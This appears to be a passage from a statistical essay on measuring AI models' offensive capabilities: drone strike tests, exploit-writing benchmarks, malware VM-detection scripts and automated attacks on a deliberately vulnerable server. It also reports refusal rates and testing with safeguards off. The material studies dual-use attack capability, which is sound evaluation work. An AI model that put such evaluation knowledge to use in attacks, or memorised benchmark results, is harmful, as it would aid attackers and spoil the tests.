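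This approach treats the nine settings as the only ones of interest. If they are instead treated as a sample of the many conditions a drone might meet, there are only nine clusters, and most provide little information about the models' relative ability. Opus 5 made about 99 of its 108 strikes in four settings. In the other five, its 300 launches produced about nine strikes, and the other models did no better. Opus 5's overall strike rate of 20% also depends on this mix of settings. Over the four easier ones alone, it would be about 41%.

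Measuring more than hits and misses could provide more information from the hard settings, as counting steps did on AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic records the closest approach for every launch, and in one shown in the post, Kimi K3's code missed the parked car by only 1.86 metres. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which develops statistical tests for comparing robot control policies, found that measures more detailed than success or failure reduce the number of trials needed. However, a better average distance would not prove that one model hits more often.

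Testing in several settings also shows whether the models' order repeats. The five models finish in the same order with the parked vehicle as at road speed. In a related test, in which the drone releases a payload over a target, the order changes between settings. Mythos 5 leads Mythos Preview on still targets (nearly 100% to 92%) and in gusting wind (7% to 4%), but trails it on steadily moving targets (69% to 77%) and on a camouflaged, zigzagging one (30% to 53%). Mythos Preview also beats Opus 5 narrowly on steadily moving targets and by nine points on the zigzagging one. Opus 5 beats Sonnet 5 in all four settings. The payload test is a different task and its launches are also clustered, so it can't settle the order in the strike test, but it gives no reason to think that Mythos Preview is generally better than Mythos 5.

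### Identical random scenarios

In the strike test, the drone's starting position relative to the vehicle and the vehicle's place on the road vary randomly from launch to launch. Every model is tested on the same set of random scenarios, so no model can score higher by drawing easier starts. An analyst can also make a paired comparison by subtracting one model's strikes from another's in the trial that used the same scenarios.

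The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two models' trial scores are correlated. If the scores vary equally and have correlation r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore cut the standard error by 29%. Anthropic has found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on popular benchmark questions. But those questions differ greatly in difficulty, whereas the scenarios within one drone setting are similar. If most of the variation between trials comes from the code each model happens to write, r may be close to zero and pairing will help little.

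Pairing doesn't remove the need to allow for clusters either. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, used paired tests to compare neighbouring models in the top ten of a public benchmark with about 12,000 questions. The benchmark was too small to distinguish four of the nine pairs reliably. When Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects, six pairs could not be reliably distinguished.

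Shared scenarios also don't control for other conditions that differ between tests. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of learning on physical robots, starts all the control policies it compares from the same positions and also alternates between them within a single session. It cites an earlier case in which a policy fell from 13 successes in 20 attempts to none in eight, from identical starting positions, after an unrelated change to the laboratory. A simulator largely avoids this problem if every model is tested on the same version.

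### Analysis by trial and the cluster bootstrap

The simplest sound analysis reduces each trial to one score, its number of strikes out of 12. Each model then has five scores per setting and 45 in total, and the spread of scores within each setting gives the standard error. The analyst doesn't need to assume a value for ρ, because any similarity between launches in a trial shows up as a larger spread between trials. The learning curve is not a problem either, because each score covers a full sequence of 12 launches. To compare two models, the analyst uses the 45 paired differences.

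Five trials are very few for conclusions about a single setting. A 95% t-interval from five values extends 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* found in simulations of clustered data that reducing the effective sample size was not enough to make intervals accurate. They also had to be widened in this way to account for the number of clusters. With five trials, some paired tests cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. One exact test calculates how often a result as extreme would occur if the sign of each paired difference were random. Five differences have only 32 combinations of signs, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, even if one model wins every trial by a wide margin.

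The cluster bootstrap is an alternative that resamples whole trials. An ordinary bootstrap would draw individual launches and so treat them as independent. For the drone data, the steps would be:

1. In each setting, draw five trials with replacement from the five that took place, keeping all 12 launches of each.
2. Calculate the strike rate in each setting and average the nine rates.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

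To compare two models, the analyst draws the same trial numbers for both and records the difference between their averages. Using the same trial numbers keeps the shared scenarios together. *ClawsBench* uses the same method with tasks as the clusters.

Another method, the hierarchical bootstrap, draws clusters and then resamples observations within each one. It suits data in which both levels are random samples. *ClusterBootstrap*, a paper on software for these methods, recommends resampling in a way that matches how the data arose. In the drone evaluation, each trial started fresh, but each launch within a trial followed from the one before, so resampling launches within a trial would make no sense.

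The cluster bootstrap needs a fair number of clusters. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, warned that one common version is valid only in large samples, and that many medical trials had too few clusters for it. With five trials, the bootstrap standard error is about 11% too small on average, and the interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five values. For a single setting, the interval would typically be only about 63% as wide as the t-interval. Combining all nine settings largely fixes the problem of estimating the spread, but the standard error is still too small unless it is multiplied by √(5/4). As with the perfect scores on the robot task, a setting in which all five trials scored zero adds nothing to the width. The t-interval is therefore safer for one setting, unless the trial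 scores are all the same, and either method is reasonable for the overall rate. Outsiders could use both methods if Anthropic published the number of strikes in each of the 45 trials for each model.

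## Many tasks, one run each: exploit benchmarks

Anthropic's drone tests gave each model hundreds of launches in only nine settings. Exploit-writing benchmarks, by contrast, usually have dozens or hundreds of tasks, sometimes with a single run at each. Even a large total number of runs may not be enough to rank models, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the evaluators happened to choose.

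### Thirteen of fifteen

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 software flaws that were public but still unpatched on some systems. GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public description of each flaw. The other nine models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one.

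GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws (87%), with a Wilson interval of 62% to 96%. This is a pass@5 result, because a flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts worked. GPT-4's success rate over all attempts was 40%, or 30 of 75 if every flaw had five attempts. Attempts at the same flaw form a cluster, so the interval for the 40% depends on how the successes were spread over the 13 flaws. A t-interval computed from the 15 flaws' separate success rates would extend between 10 and 21 points on each side. ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* gave the 87% as GPT-4's success rate without mentioning the five attempts. Fang and colleagues used the 40% to estimate that one working exploit cost $8.80, at $3.52 per attempt.

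Both intervals treat the 15 flaws as a random sample, which they were not. Fang and colleagues used only open-source software and dropped any flaw they couldn't reproduce. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) objected that the set was small and consisted mostly of flaws in web frameworks. A larger set chosen in the same way would give a narrower interval but no more evidence about closed-source products. Each flaw also accounted for nearly seven percentage points of the success rate, so the chance inclusion or exclusion of one could noticeably change the result. Fang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 failed on one of the two flaws it couldn't exploit because the detailed description was in Chinese and the prompt was in English.

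The zero scores are evidence only about the nine models that received them. Fang and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's main commercial rivals, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the study could not show that GPT-4 was the only model with this ability.

### 162 risky requests

More recent benchmarks are much larger. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, collected 430 vulnerabilities and made three separate requests about each one: find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit. Ten models each had one run at each of the 1,290 requests, with a budget of five million tokens per run.

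A program can check the answers to 401 of these requests: 190 explanations, 125 proofs of concept and 86 exploits. For proofs of concept and exploits, it replays the model's submission on a vulnerable and a patched version of the software. The submission must work on the vulnerable version and fail on the patched one, so a model can't get credit for a different flaw.

The three open-weight models in the test (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro) succeeded on 59.3% to 63.6% of the "risky" requests. Saebo and colleagues don't state how many requests were risky, but the total can be worked out from their definitions. Security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings meaning less work would remain to turn it into an attack. Proofs of concept rated 3 or 4 count as risky, as do all exploits. The checked subset has 76 such proofs of concept and 86 exploits,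 or 162 requests in total, so the models' scores range from 96 to 103 successes.

A difference of seven successes is not enough to rank the three models. The Wilson intervals are 52% to 67% and 56% to 71%, and a test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives p = 0.42. The 162 requests also come from only 111 vulnerabilities, 51 of which supply both a proof of concept and an exploit. The boundary of the risky group is uncertain too, since pairs of experts disagree about 18% of the time on whether a proof of concept belongs in it.

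### Five models with no measured exploit ability

Five of the seven closed models refused all 860 requests for a proof of concept or an exploit, so they scored zero on them. These were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, both GPT-6.1 models (Sol and Terra) and Claude Opus 5.5. The zeros correctly describe what an ordinary user could get from these products, but they don't measure the models' ability. With its safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every finished run on AISI's Zero Energy network. OpenAI, also testing without production safeguards, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits.

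The other two closed models refused only some of the requests. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 41.4% of the risky requests and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.6%, with refusals counted as failures. Ranked by these scores, all three open-weight models would place above every closed model, although the best open-weight model in AISI's comparison was four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

Providers' filters and automatic switches to weaker models accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Some refusals came late in a run. Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal, and in 12 refused runs, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left working code in its workspace.

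Looking only at accepted requests does not solve the problem. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted and Opus 4.8 on 60.3%. Saebo and colleagues attribute this gap to Opus 5.5's greater capability, which may be right. But Opus 5.5 accepted only 37.6% of the safe requests, and the two models attempted different sets of requests, which could also explain the gap.

### Which tasks, and which runs

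Saebo and colleagues report no error bars because they made only one run per request. But one run per task is enough to calculate an interval for the overall success rate, and a formula from Miller shows why.

Each task i has its own success rate, pᵢ, and a benchmark score varies for two reasons. Another set of tasks might have been easier or harder, and another run at the same task might have gone differently. For T tasks with K runs each, the variance of the average score is

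(task variance)/T + (run variance)/(T × K).

The task variance is the variance of the rates pᵢ across tasks. The run variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single pass-or-fail run. More tasks reduce both terms, while more runs per task reduce only the second.

With one run per task, the two variances add. If p is the average of the per-task rates pᵢ, the task variance is the average of pᵢ² minus p², and the run variance is p minus the average of pᵢ². The pᵢ² terms cancel, leaving p(1 − p), the ordinary binomial variance. The Wilson interval therefore covers both kinds of uncertainty, provided the tasks are independent and resemble a random sample of the tasks of interest.

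The same cancellation means that one run per task can't show how much of the variance is of each kind. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of solving each task, while another always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one run on each of 162 tasks, the two would produce the same sort of data, and both scores would have a standard error of 3.8 points. Ten runs per task would reduce the first model's standard error to 1.2 points and leave the second's unchanged.

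One run also says very little about a model's success rate on a single task. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 2.5% to 100% after one success, and from 0% to 97.5% after one failure. CyberDualEval's results can therefore show that an open-weight model succeeds on roughly 60% of such requests, but not that it can reliably exploit any particular vulnerability on the list.

Miller advises against removing the run variance by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. In his example, the rates pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a task variance of 1/12 and a run variance of 1/6. If a temperature of zero makes the model always solve the tasks it used to solve more than half the time and always fail the others, the run variance disappears but the task variance rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce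 it.

Whether the interval should include task variance depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For this reason, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend an explicit statistical model in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, the rate on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because only run variance matters, so two models can differ significantly on the list but not in the population. An evaluator with one run per task has to use the wider interval for both measures or assume a model of how difficulty varies.

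People who read exploit benchmarks usually care about the wider population of tasks, so the choice of tasks matters in ways that no interval captures. Saebo and colleagues selected the checked requests by whether they could build a reliable test for them. Of the 86 exploits, 60 come from Vulhub, a collection of flaws in web applications and network services, and none come from the 74 memory-safety flaws taken from another benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen the older flaws in ExploitBench during training, so it built a second version from flaws less than three months old.

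Experts' difficulty labels do not reliably correct for an unbalanced set of tasks either. NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard question writers thought their science questions were and how hard the questions were for 22 language models. Irregular similarly found that, on its FrontierCyber benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled Easy, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, but none of the Elite ones.

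### Two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which the drone tests' shared scenarios also allow. Pairing largely cancels the error from an unusually hard set of tasks, but it doesn't cancel the luck of individual runs, because one model's luck is unrelated to the other's.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of variance for many pairs of models. Models with similar overall scores tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, so run variance usually made up most of what remained after pairing, and repeated runs could make comparisons much more precise. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems introduced by Chen and colleagues. With one run per problem and no pairing, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference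 to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averages over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

CyberDualEval is almost exactly that size, with 162 risky requests, and the open-weight models differ by at most 4.3 points. Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers without task-by-task results: the standard error of a paired difference is roughly the standard error of one model's score. Here that is 3.8 points, which gives p = 0.26 for the 4.3-point difference. The rule comes from benchmarks of mathematics, ordinary programming and similar skills, so it may not hold for exploits, but it leads to the same conclusion as the unpaired test, that the order of the models means little.

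### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for pass-or-fail results. It counts the tasks that only the first model solved (b) and those that only the second solved (c). It ignores tasks that both or neither solved, because they carry no information about which model is better. If the models are equally good, each counted task is equally likely to have been solved by either one, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

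There are two versions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the large-sample version, which compares

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) also chooses the exact version, because some of its counts are small. Exploit benchmarks often have small counts too.

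The test works equally well for comparing one model under two conditions. Saebo and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro to write exploits for the same vulnerabilities with and without a reference proof of concept. Among the 27 vulnerabilities whose proofs of concept were rated 4, the highest risk rating, DeepSeek succeeded on 15 without the reference and 26 with it. Among the 24 rated 3, it succeeded on 14 without the reference and 17 with it.

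McNemar's test uses the number of vulnerabilities that changed from failure to success and the number that changed from success to failure. Saebo and colleagues give only the totals, but in the group of 27, DeepSeek failed only once with the reference, so at most one vulnerability can have changed from success to failure. Either 11 changed to success and none to failure, or 12 changed to success and one to failure. The exact test gives p = 2 × (1/2)¹¹ = 0.001 in the first case and 0.003 in the second, so the reference clearly helped.

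The table applies the same reasoning to all four comparisons.

| Exploits written | Without reference | With reference | Improved–worsened | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, rating 4 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 11–0 or 12–1 | 0.001 or 0.003 |
| DeepSeek, rating 3 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 3–0 up to 10–7 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| MiMo, rating 4 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 5–0 or 6–1 | 0.06 or 0.13 |
| MiMo, rating 3 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7–0 up to 13–6 | 0.02 to 0.17 |

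DeepSeek's gain in the group of 24 is not significant, however the individual task results changed. MiMo's gain there is significant only if no more than one vulnerability got worse, so judging it requires the task-by-task results. Some vulnerabilities will probably get worse even if the reference never does any harm, because each condition had only one run. A model that solves a task half the time in both conditions will get different results in the two runs half the time.

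Saebo and colleagues conclude that a proof of concept's rating correlates strongly with the effort needed to turn it into an exploit. The success counts alone give mixed support for this. The reference helped DeepSeek much more at rating 4 than at rating 3, but it helped MiMo more at rating 3. MiMo had already solved 21 of the 27 rating 4 vulnerabilities, which left little room for improvement. They also base this conclusion on token use, which fell sharply for both models in both groups.

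McNemar's test can also be applied to the ranking of the open-weight models. The best and worst differ by seven successes, which would be significant only if they had different results on nine requests or fewer (eight to one, p = 0.04). With 11 disagreements, split nine to two, p is already 0.07. For the difference to be significant, two models that each solve about 60% of the requests would have to agree on at least 153 of 162, which is improbable with one run each.

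A large enough gap between two models is statistically significant no matter how many challenges both solved. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Even if they solved none of the same challenges, the least favourable case for GPT-6 Astra, p would be far below 0.001.

### Resampling the challenges

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) made three runs per task on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions. Its intervals come from a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole challenges, so they account for both the choice of challenges and random variation between runs.

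GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.0% of its runs (interval 87% to 99%) and DeepSeek v4 Flash in 86.3% (77% to 95%). These intervals overlap by nearly eight points, but both models faced the same challenges, so their results can be paired. The paired bootstrap gives a difference of 7.7 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 15.4, which excludes zero. If the models had faced different challenges, combining their separate intervals by Newcombe's method would give an interval of about −3 to 18 points for the difference. Pairing makes the interval about a third narrower.

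This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 scored higher under these conditions, but the conditions also had a large effect on scores. When Kassianik and colleagues recalculated DeepSeek's score with a limit of $0.80 per run instead of $2.10, it fell by ten points, which is more than the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score is also close to the maximum. It failed seven runs, and Kassianik and colleagues count all seven as refusals, so it solved every challenge it did not refuse. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* cites near-maximum scores on older benchmarks as a reason for building a harder one.

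Refusals had a much larger effect on other models. In early July, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 runs and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. Luna scored 79.5% and Terra 65.8%. Later that month, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, the order of the three GPT-5.6 models reversed, with Sol at 87.2%, Terra at 85.5% and Luna at 72.6%. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two dates. They describe their intervals as robustness checks rather than inferences about a wider population, and no interval computed from the first runs could have allowed for a change in access rules.

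### Solved at least once

GPT-6 Astra solved at least once 20 of the 22 challenges (91%) in Irregular's Atomic suite. This percentage is not comparable with the Cybench and CyberDualEval scores, which are average success rates. More attempts can only raise the percentage of challenges solved at least once, and Irregular does not state how many attempts each challenge had.

However, GPT-6 Astra's averages on the same suite were 100% in two of the three areas and 52% in the third. Both unsolved challenges must therefore be in the third area, where about half of all attempts failed. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% in that area, so the new model showed no real improvement.

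The gap between a model's average success rate and the share of tasks it solves at least once can be as large as the gap between two models. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten longer scenarios, GPT-6 Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Sol's average was 27%. If Sol had a 27% chance of solving each scenario on every attempt, it would be expected to solve 79% of them at least once in five attempts. Comparing that figure with GPT-6 Astra's average would make Sol, the weaker model, appear to be 20 points ahead.

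Comparisons over time have the same problem. GPT-4 scored 87% in 2024 with five attempts at each flaw, while the open-weight models scored 59% to 64% in 2026 with one. GPT-4's one-attempt score was 40%, but even this is only roughly comparable, because GPT-4 was tested on a different set of 15 mostly web-related flaws and the researchers judged success by hand.

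## From twenty runs to a hundred per model

CyberDualEval ran each of more than a thousand requests once. Evaluators can instead run a single task many times, which gives a precise success rate but only for that task. The security company Netskope ran twenty trials per model in each of three environments, and an independent researcher, Galip Erdem, ran each model a hundred times against one server.

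### Netskope's twenty trials

Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) describes a test of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, two now-outdated OpenAI models from 2023. Each had to write a Python script that detects whether it is running on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Administrators use such checks to keep track of their systems, and malware uses them to avoid analysis. Netskope tested the scripts on VMware Workstation (which runs virtual machines on a PC), an Amazon cloud desktop and a physical computer. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer.

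| Passes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Difference in points (95% Newcombe interval) | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware Workstation | 12/20 | 10/20 | 10 (−19 to 37) | 0.75 |
| Amazon cloud desktop | 2/20 | 3/20 | −5 (−27 to 17) | 1.00 |
| Physical computer | 18/20 | 18/20 | 0 (−21 to 21) | 1.00 |

None of these results shows a significant difference between the models. Over all three environments, GPT-3.5-Turbo passed 32 of 60 runs and GPT-4 passed 31. On VMware, where GPT-4 passed 10 of 20, GPT-3.5-Turbo would have needed at least 17 passes for Fisher's test to find a significant difference. The environments differed much more than the models did. Each model passed 18 of 20 runs on the physical computer and at most three on the cloud desktop, a difference with p below 0.001 for each model.

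The right answer was "yes" on the cloud desktop and "no" on the physical computer, so this gap doesn't simply mean that the cloud desktop was harder. A script that always answered "no" would pass every time on the physical computer and fail everywhere else. The 18 passes therefore show that the scripts rarely crashed or raised false alarms, but they don't show that the scripts could detect anything.

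In a preliminary Netskope test, GPT-5 passed 18 of 20 trials on the cloud desktop, compared with three passes for GPT-4. The p-value is below 0.001, so twenty trials are enough when the difference is this large. A script that always answered "yes" would have done just as well on the cloud desktop, though better code is the more likely explanation for GPT-5's result. GPT-5's score on the physical computer would settle the question, but Netskope doesn't give one.

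### Twenty scripts, or one script twenty times

A score of 12 out of 20 could mean that the model wrote 20 scripts and 12 of them worked, or that it wrote one script that worked in 12 of 20 executions. The first score estimates how often the model writes a working script. The second estimates how reliable one script is, and provides only one observation of the model itself. Executing that script more times would measure its reliability more precisely, but would provide no more information about what the model would write next time.

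Netskope does not say which it did. Its rule for when "a script" passes suggests separate scripts, and TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats* also refers to scripts in the plural.

The counts are better evidence of how many different scripts Netskope tested. A script of this kind looks for mostly fixed features of the machine, so repeated executions on the same machine should nearly always give the same result. One script executed twenty times would then score 0 or 20, and four scripts executed five times each would score a multiple of five. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 2 and GPT-4 scored 3. These counts have no common divisor above one, so if Netskope treated both models alike, it probably tested twenty different scripts per model in each environment. Erratic scripts could also produce such counts, but that seems less likely.

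TechRadar adds that "the same scripts" worked on the physical computer and failed in the cloud. If so, the results are paired across environments, and McNemar's test is the right way to compare them. It gives p below 0.001 for both models, whichever scripts succeeded in each environment. At most three of GPT-4's twenty scripts, and two of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, would then have given the right answer in all three environments. This count is more useful than any of the published scores, because a working detector has to be right on both kinds of machine.

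Netskope wanted to know whether malware could rely on a model to write new code each time it ran, so the right measure is the share of new scripts that work. Measuring how reliably a single saved script works would require running that script repeatedly. A study can do both, for example by running twenty scripts five times each, but each script is then a cluster, as in the drone trials.

### A hundred runs against one server

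Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each. By comparison, the studies of AI hacking reviewed in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) used a median of five runs per model, and none used more than ten.

Erdem set up a target server with three deliberately weak services. One was an online shop open to SQL injection, in which the database runs an attacker's input as a command. The others were a remote login with a weak password and a file server, open to anyone, that held a file of credentials. A run counted as a complete success if the model exploited the shop, logged in remotely and listed the files. Each run had a limit of 25 turns. The table gives the success rates with 95% Wilson intervals.

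| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 92% (85–96) | 69% (59–77) | 69% (59–77) | 44% (35–54) |
| Remote login | 92% (85–96) | 83% (74–89) | 63% (53–72) | 42% (33–52) |
| Files listed | 85% (77–91) | 98% (93–99) | 61% (51–70) | 79% (70–86) |
| Files downloaded | 32% (24–42) | 70% (60–78) | 60% (50–69) | 77% (68–84) |
| Credentials read | 2% (1–7) | 52% (42–62) | 26% (18–35) | 60% (50–69) |
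| All three services | 85% (77–91) | 56% (46–65) | 61% (51–70) | 25% (18–34) |

On SQL injection, chance can no longer explain Gemini's lead or Qwen's last place. Gemini's 92 successes in a hundred runs, against 69 each for GPT-4o-mini and Claude, give p = 0.0001, whereas a similar gap in twenty runs each, 18 against 14, would have given p = 0.24. GPT-4o-mini and Claude are tied at 69%, but even after a hundred runs their true rates could differ by about 13 points in either direction.

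Several other differences between models are also still not statistically significant. Gemini leads GPT-4o-mini by nine points on remote login, but the Newcombe interval runs from just below zero to 18. There is no significant difference between Gemini and Qwen on listing files (p = 0.36), between Qwen and GPT-4o-mini on reading credentials (p = 0.32), or between Claude and GPT-4o-mini on complete success (p = 0.57).

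The leading model also changes from one service to another. Gemini is first on SQL injection and remote login, GPT-4o-mini on listing files, and Qwen on downloading files and reading credentials, where Gemini comes last. A trial with ten runs per model would have missed some of these differences. If the true rates for listing files are 98% and 85%, it would show a significant lead for GPT-4o-mini less than 1% of the time. It would detect the much larger gap between Gemini and Qwen on reading credentials about three times in four.

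The overall ranking therefore depends on what counts as success. Gemini has the most complete successes, but a complete success required only listing the files. If Erdem had also required the model to read the credentials, Gemini's success rate would have been at most 2%, and it would have ranked last.

### Service errors that looked like failures

Claude exploited all three services in 61 of its 100 runs, none in 31, and one or two in the remaining eight. The average is 1.9 services per run, but Claude exploited exactly two in only two runs.

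The cause was server errors, not the model. Of the 1,135 requests that Erdem's software sent to Anthropic during these runs, 91 failed because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The software did not retry these requests, and from the third turn on, a single failure of this kind ended the run. These errors cut short 39 runs. In 32 of those, errors made up a large share of the run, and 31 of the 32 exploited nothing.

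All 58 runs without an error were complete successes. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for 58 out of 58 is 94%, which is above the interval for the 61% in the table. Using only these runs would move Claude from second place to first on complete success, ahead of Gemini's 85 in 100 (p = 0.001).

The table counts interrupted runs as failures, so it understates how well Claude performs when the service is working. Erdem argues that the errors make Claude's rates less precise but do not bias them, because the errors had nothing to do with the model's behavior. That would be right if the rates left out the interrupted runs. Erdem also takes the many non-overlapping intervals as confirmation of "genuine model-level effects". They are good evidence that the differences are not due to chance, but over a hundred runs a faulty connection can produce a highly significant difference between two equally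 good models.

A ten-run trial would typically have given Claude about six complete successes and three complete failures, which looks like an ordinary success rate of 60%. The result would also have depended on when the trial took place, because the errors became more frequent over the seven hours of testing. Claude's success rate on SQL injection fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50 (p = 0.002). The other three models showed no such trend.

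The large sample made the pattern visible but did not explain it. In an earlier draft, Erdem took the errors for safety refusals and reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs. A check of the logs showed that all 91 supposed refusals were the same overload message, which arrived in about half a second, much faster than the model's normal replies. Erdem withdrew the 42% figure and found no lasting refusals by any model in the 400 runs, although the software re-prompted any model that refused in the first two turns.

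Counting interrupted runs as failures lowers the measured success rate by the share of runs interrupted multiplied by the success rate those runs would otherwise have had. Both were high in Erdem's study. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a milder case on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks. Under strict memory and processor limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the limits cut this to 2.1% without significantly changing the score (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway.

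Removing the limits altogether reduced the errors to 0.5% and raised the score by six points compared with the strict limits (p < 0.01). By then the extra memory was also helping the model solve tasks, for example by letting it install large software packages. It is hard to call a crash purely an infrastructure failure if the model could have written a program that used less memory. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the test conditions are known to match. It also suggests spreading runs over several days, because it noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates vary with the time of day.

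Evaluators can exclude interrupted runs, as AISI did when an infrastructure fault stopped one of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. This is fair if interruptions are unrelated to how well a run is going. In Erdem's study, a long run that was going badly would make more requests than a short one, so it would be more likely to hit an error. Excluding every run with an error could make the model look better than it is. Retrying a failed request within the same run would avoid most of the problem.

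Claude also ran at the default temperature of 1.0 because Erdem omitted the setting, which was 0.3 for the other three models. Qwen kept its full history during a run, while the other models kept only the opening instructions and about the last five exchanges. That may have helped Qwen use credentials it had found earlier. Claude and Qwen ran against one copy of the server, and Gemini and GPT-4o-mini ran against another.

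Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are the only pair that shared a server, a temperature setting and a history limit, so their comparison is the most trustworthy of the six. Gemini was clearly better at SQL injection and at completing all three services, and GPT-4o-mini at listing files and reading credentials.

### Six pairs and several outcomes

Four models form six pairs. Erdem tested each pair on four of the outcomes in the table, for 24 tests, and ran 13 more on other behavior, such as the number of turns taken. If no model differed from any other, a 5% threshold would produce an average of nearly two false alarms in 37 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26% for six tests, 71% for 24 and 85% for 37. Tests that share a model are not independent, so these chances are a rough guide, but the dependence does not change the average number of false alarms.

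The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For six tests, p must be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Holm's correction is less strict. As *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* explains, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, and so on. Once a p-value is not below its threshold, the analyst treats that comparison and all later ones as not significant.

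The six comparisons on listing files show how it works. The adjusted p-value is the original multiplied by the number of tests that remain, and the analyst can compare it directly with 0.05. (If an adjusted value comes out lower than the one before it, the analyst raises it to match.)

| Files listed | p | Holm threshold | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini 98%, Claude 61% | < 0.001 | 0.0083 | < 0.001 |
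| GPT-4o-mini 98%, Qwen 79% | 0.00007 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |
| Gemini 85%, Claude 61% | 0.0002 | 0.0125 | 0.0008 |
| GPT-4o-mini 98%, Gemini 85% | 0.002 | 0.0167 | 0.006 |
| Qwen 79%, Claude 61% | 0.009 | 0.0250 | 0.018 |
| Gemini 85%, Qwen 79% | 0.36 | 0.0500 | 0.36 |

Holm's correction leaves five significant differences. Bonferroni would leave four, because the p-value for Qwen against Claude, 0.009, is just above its threshold of 0.0083. *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* notes that Holm's method always finds at least as many differences as Bonferroni.

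Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false alarms. Suppose k of the comparisons involve no real difference. When the analyst reaches the first of these in the sorted list, at least k tests remain, including that one, so the threshold is no higher than 0.05/k. The chance that any of these k comparisons has a p-value below 0.05/k is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

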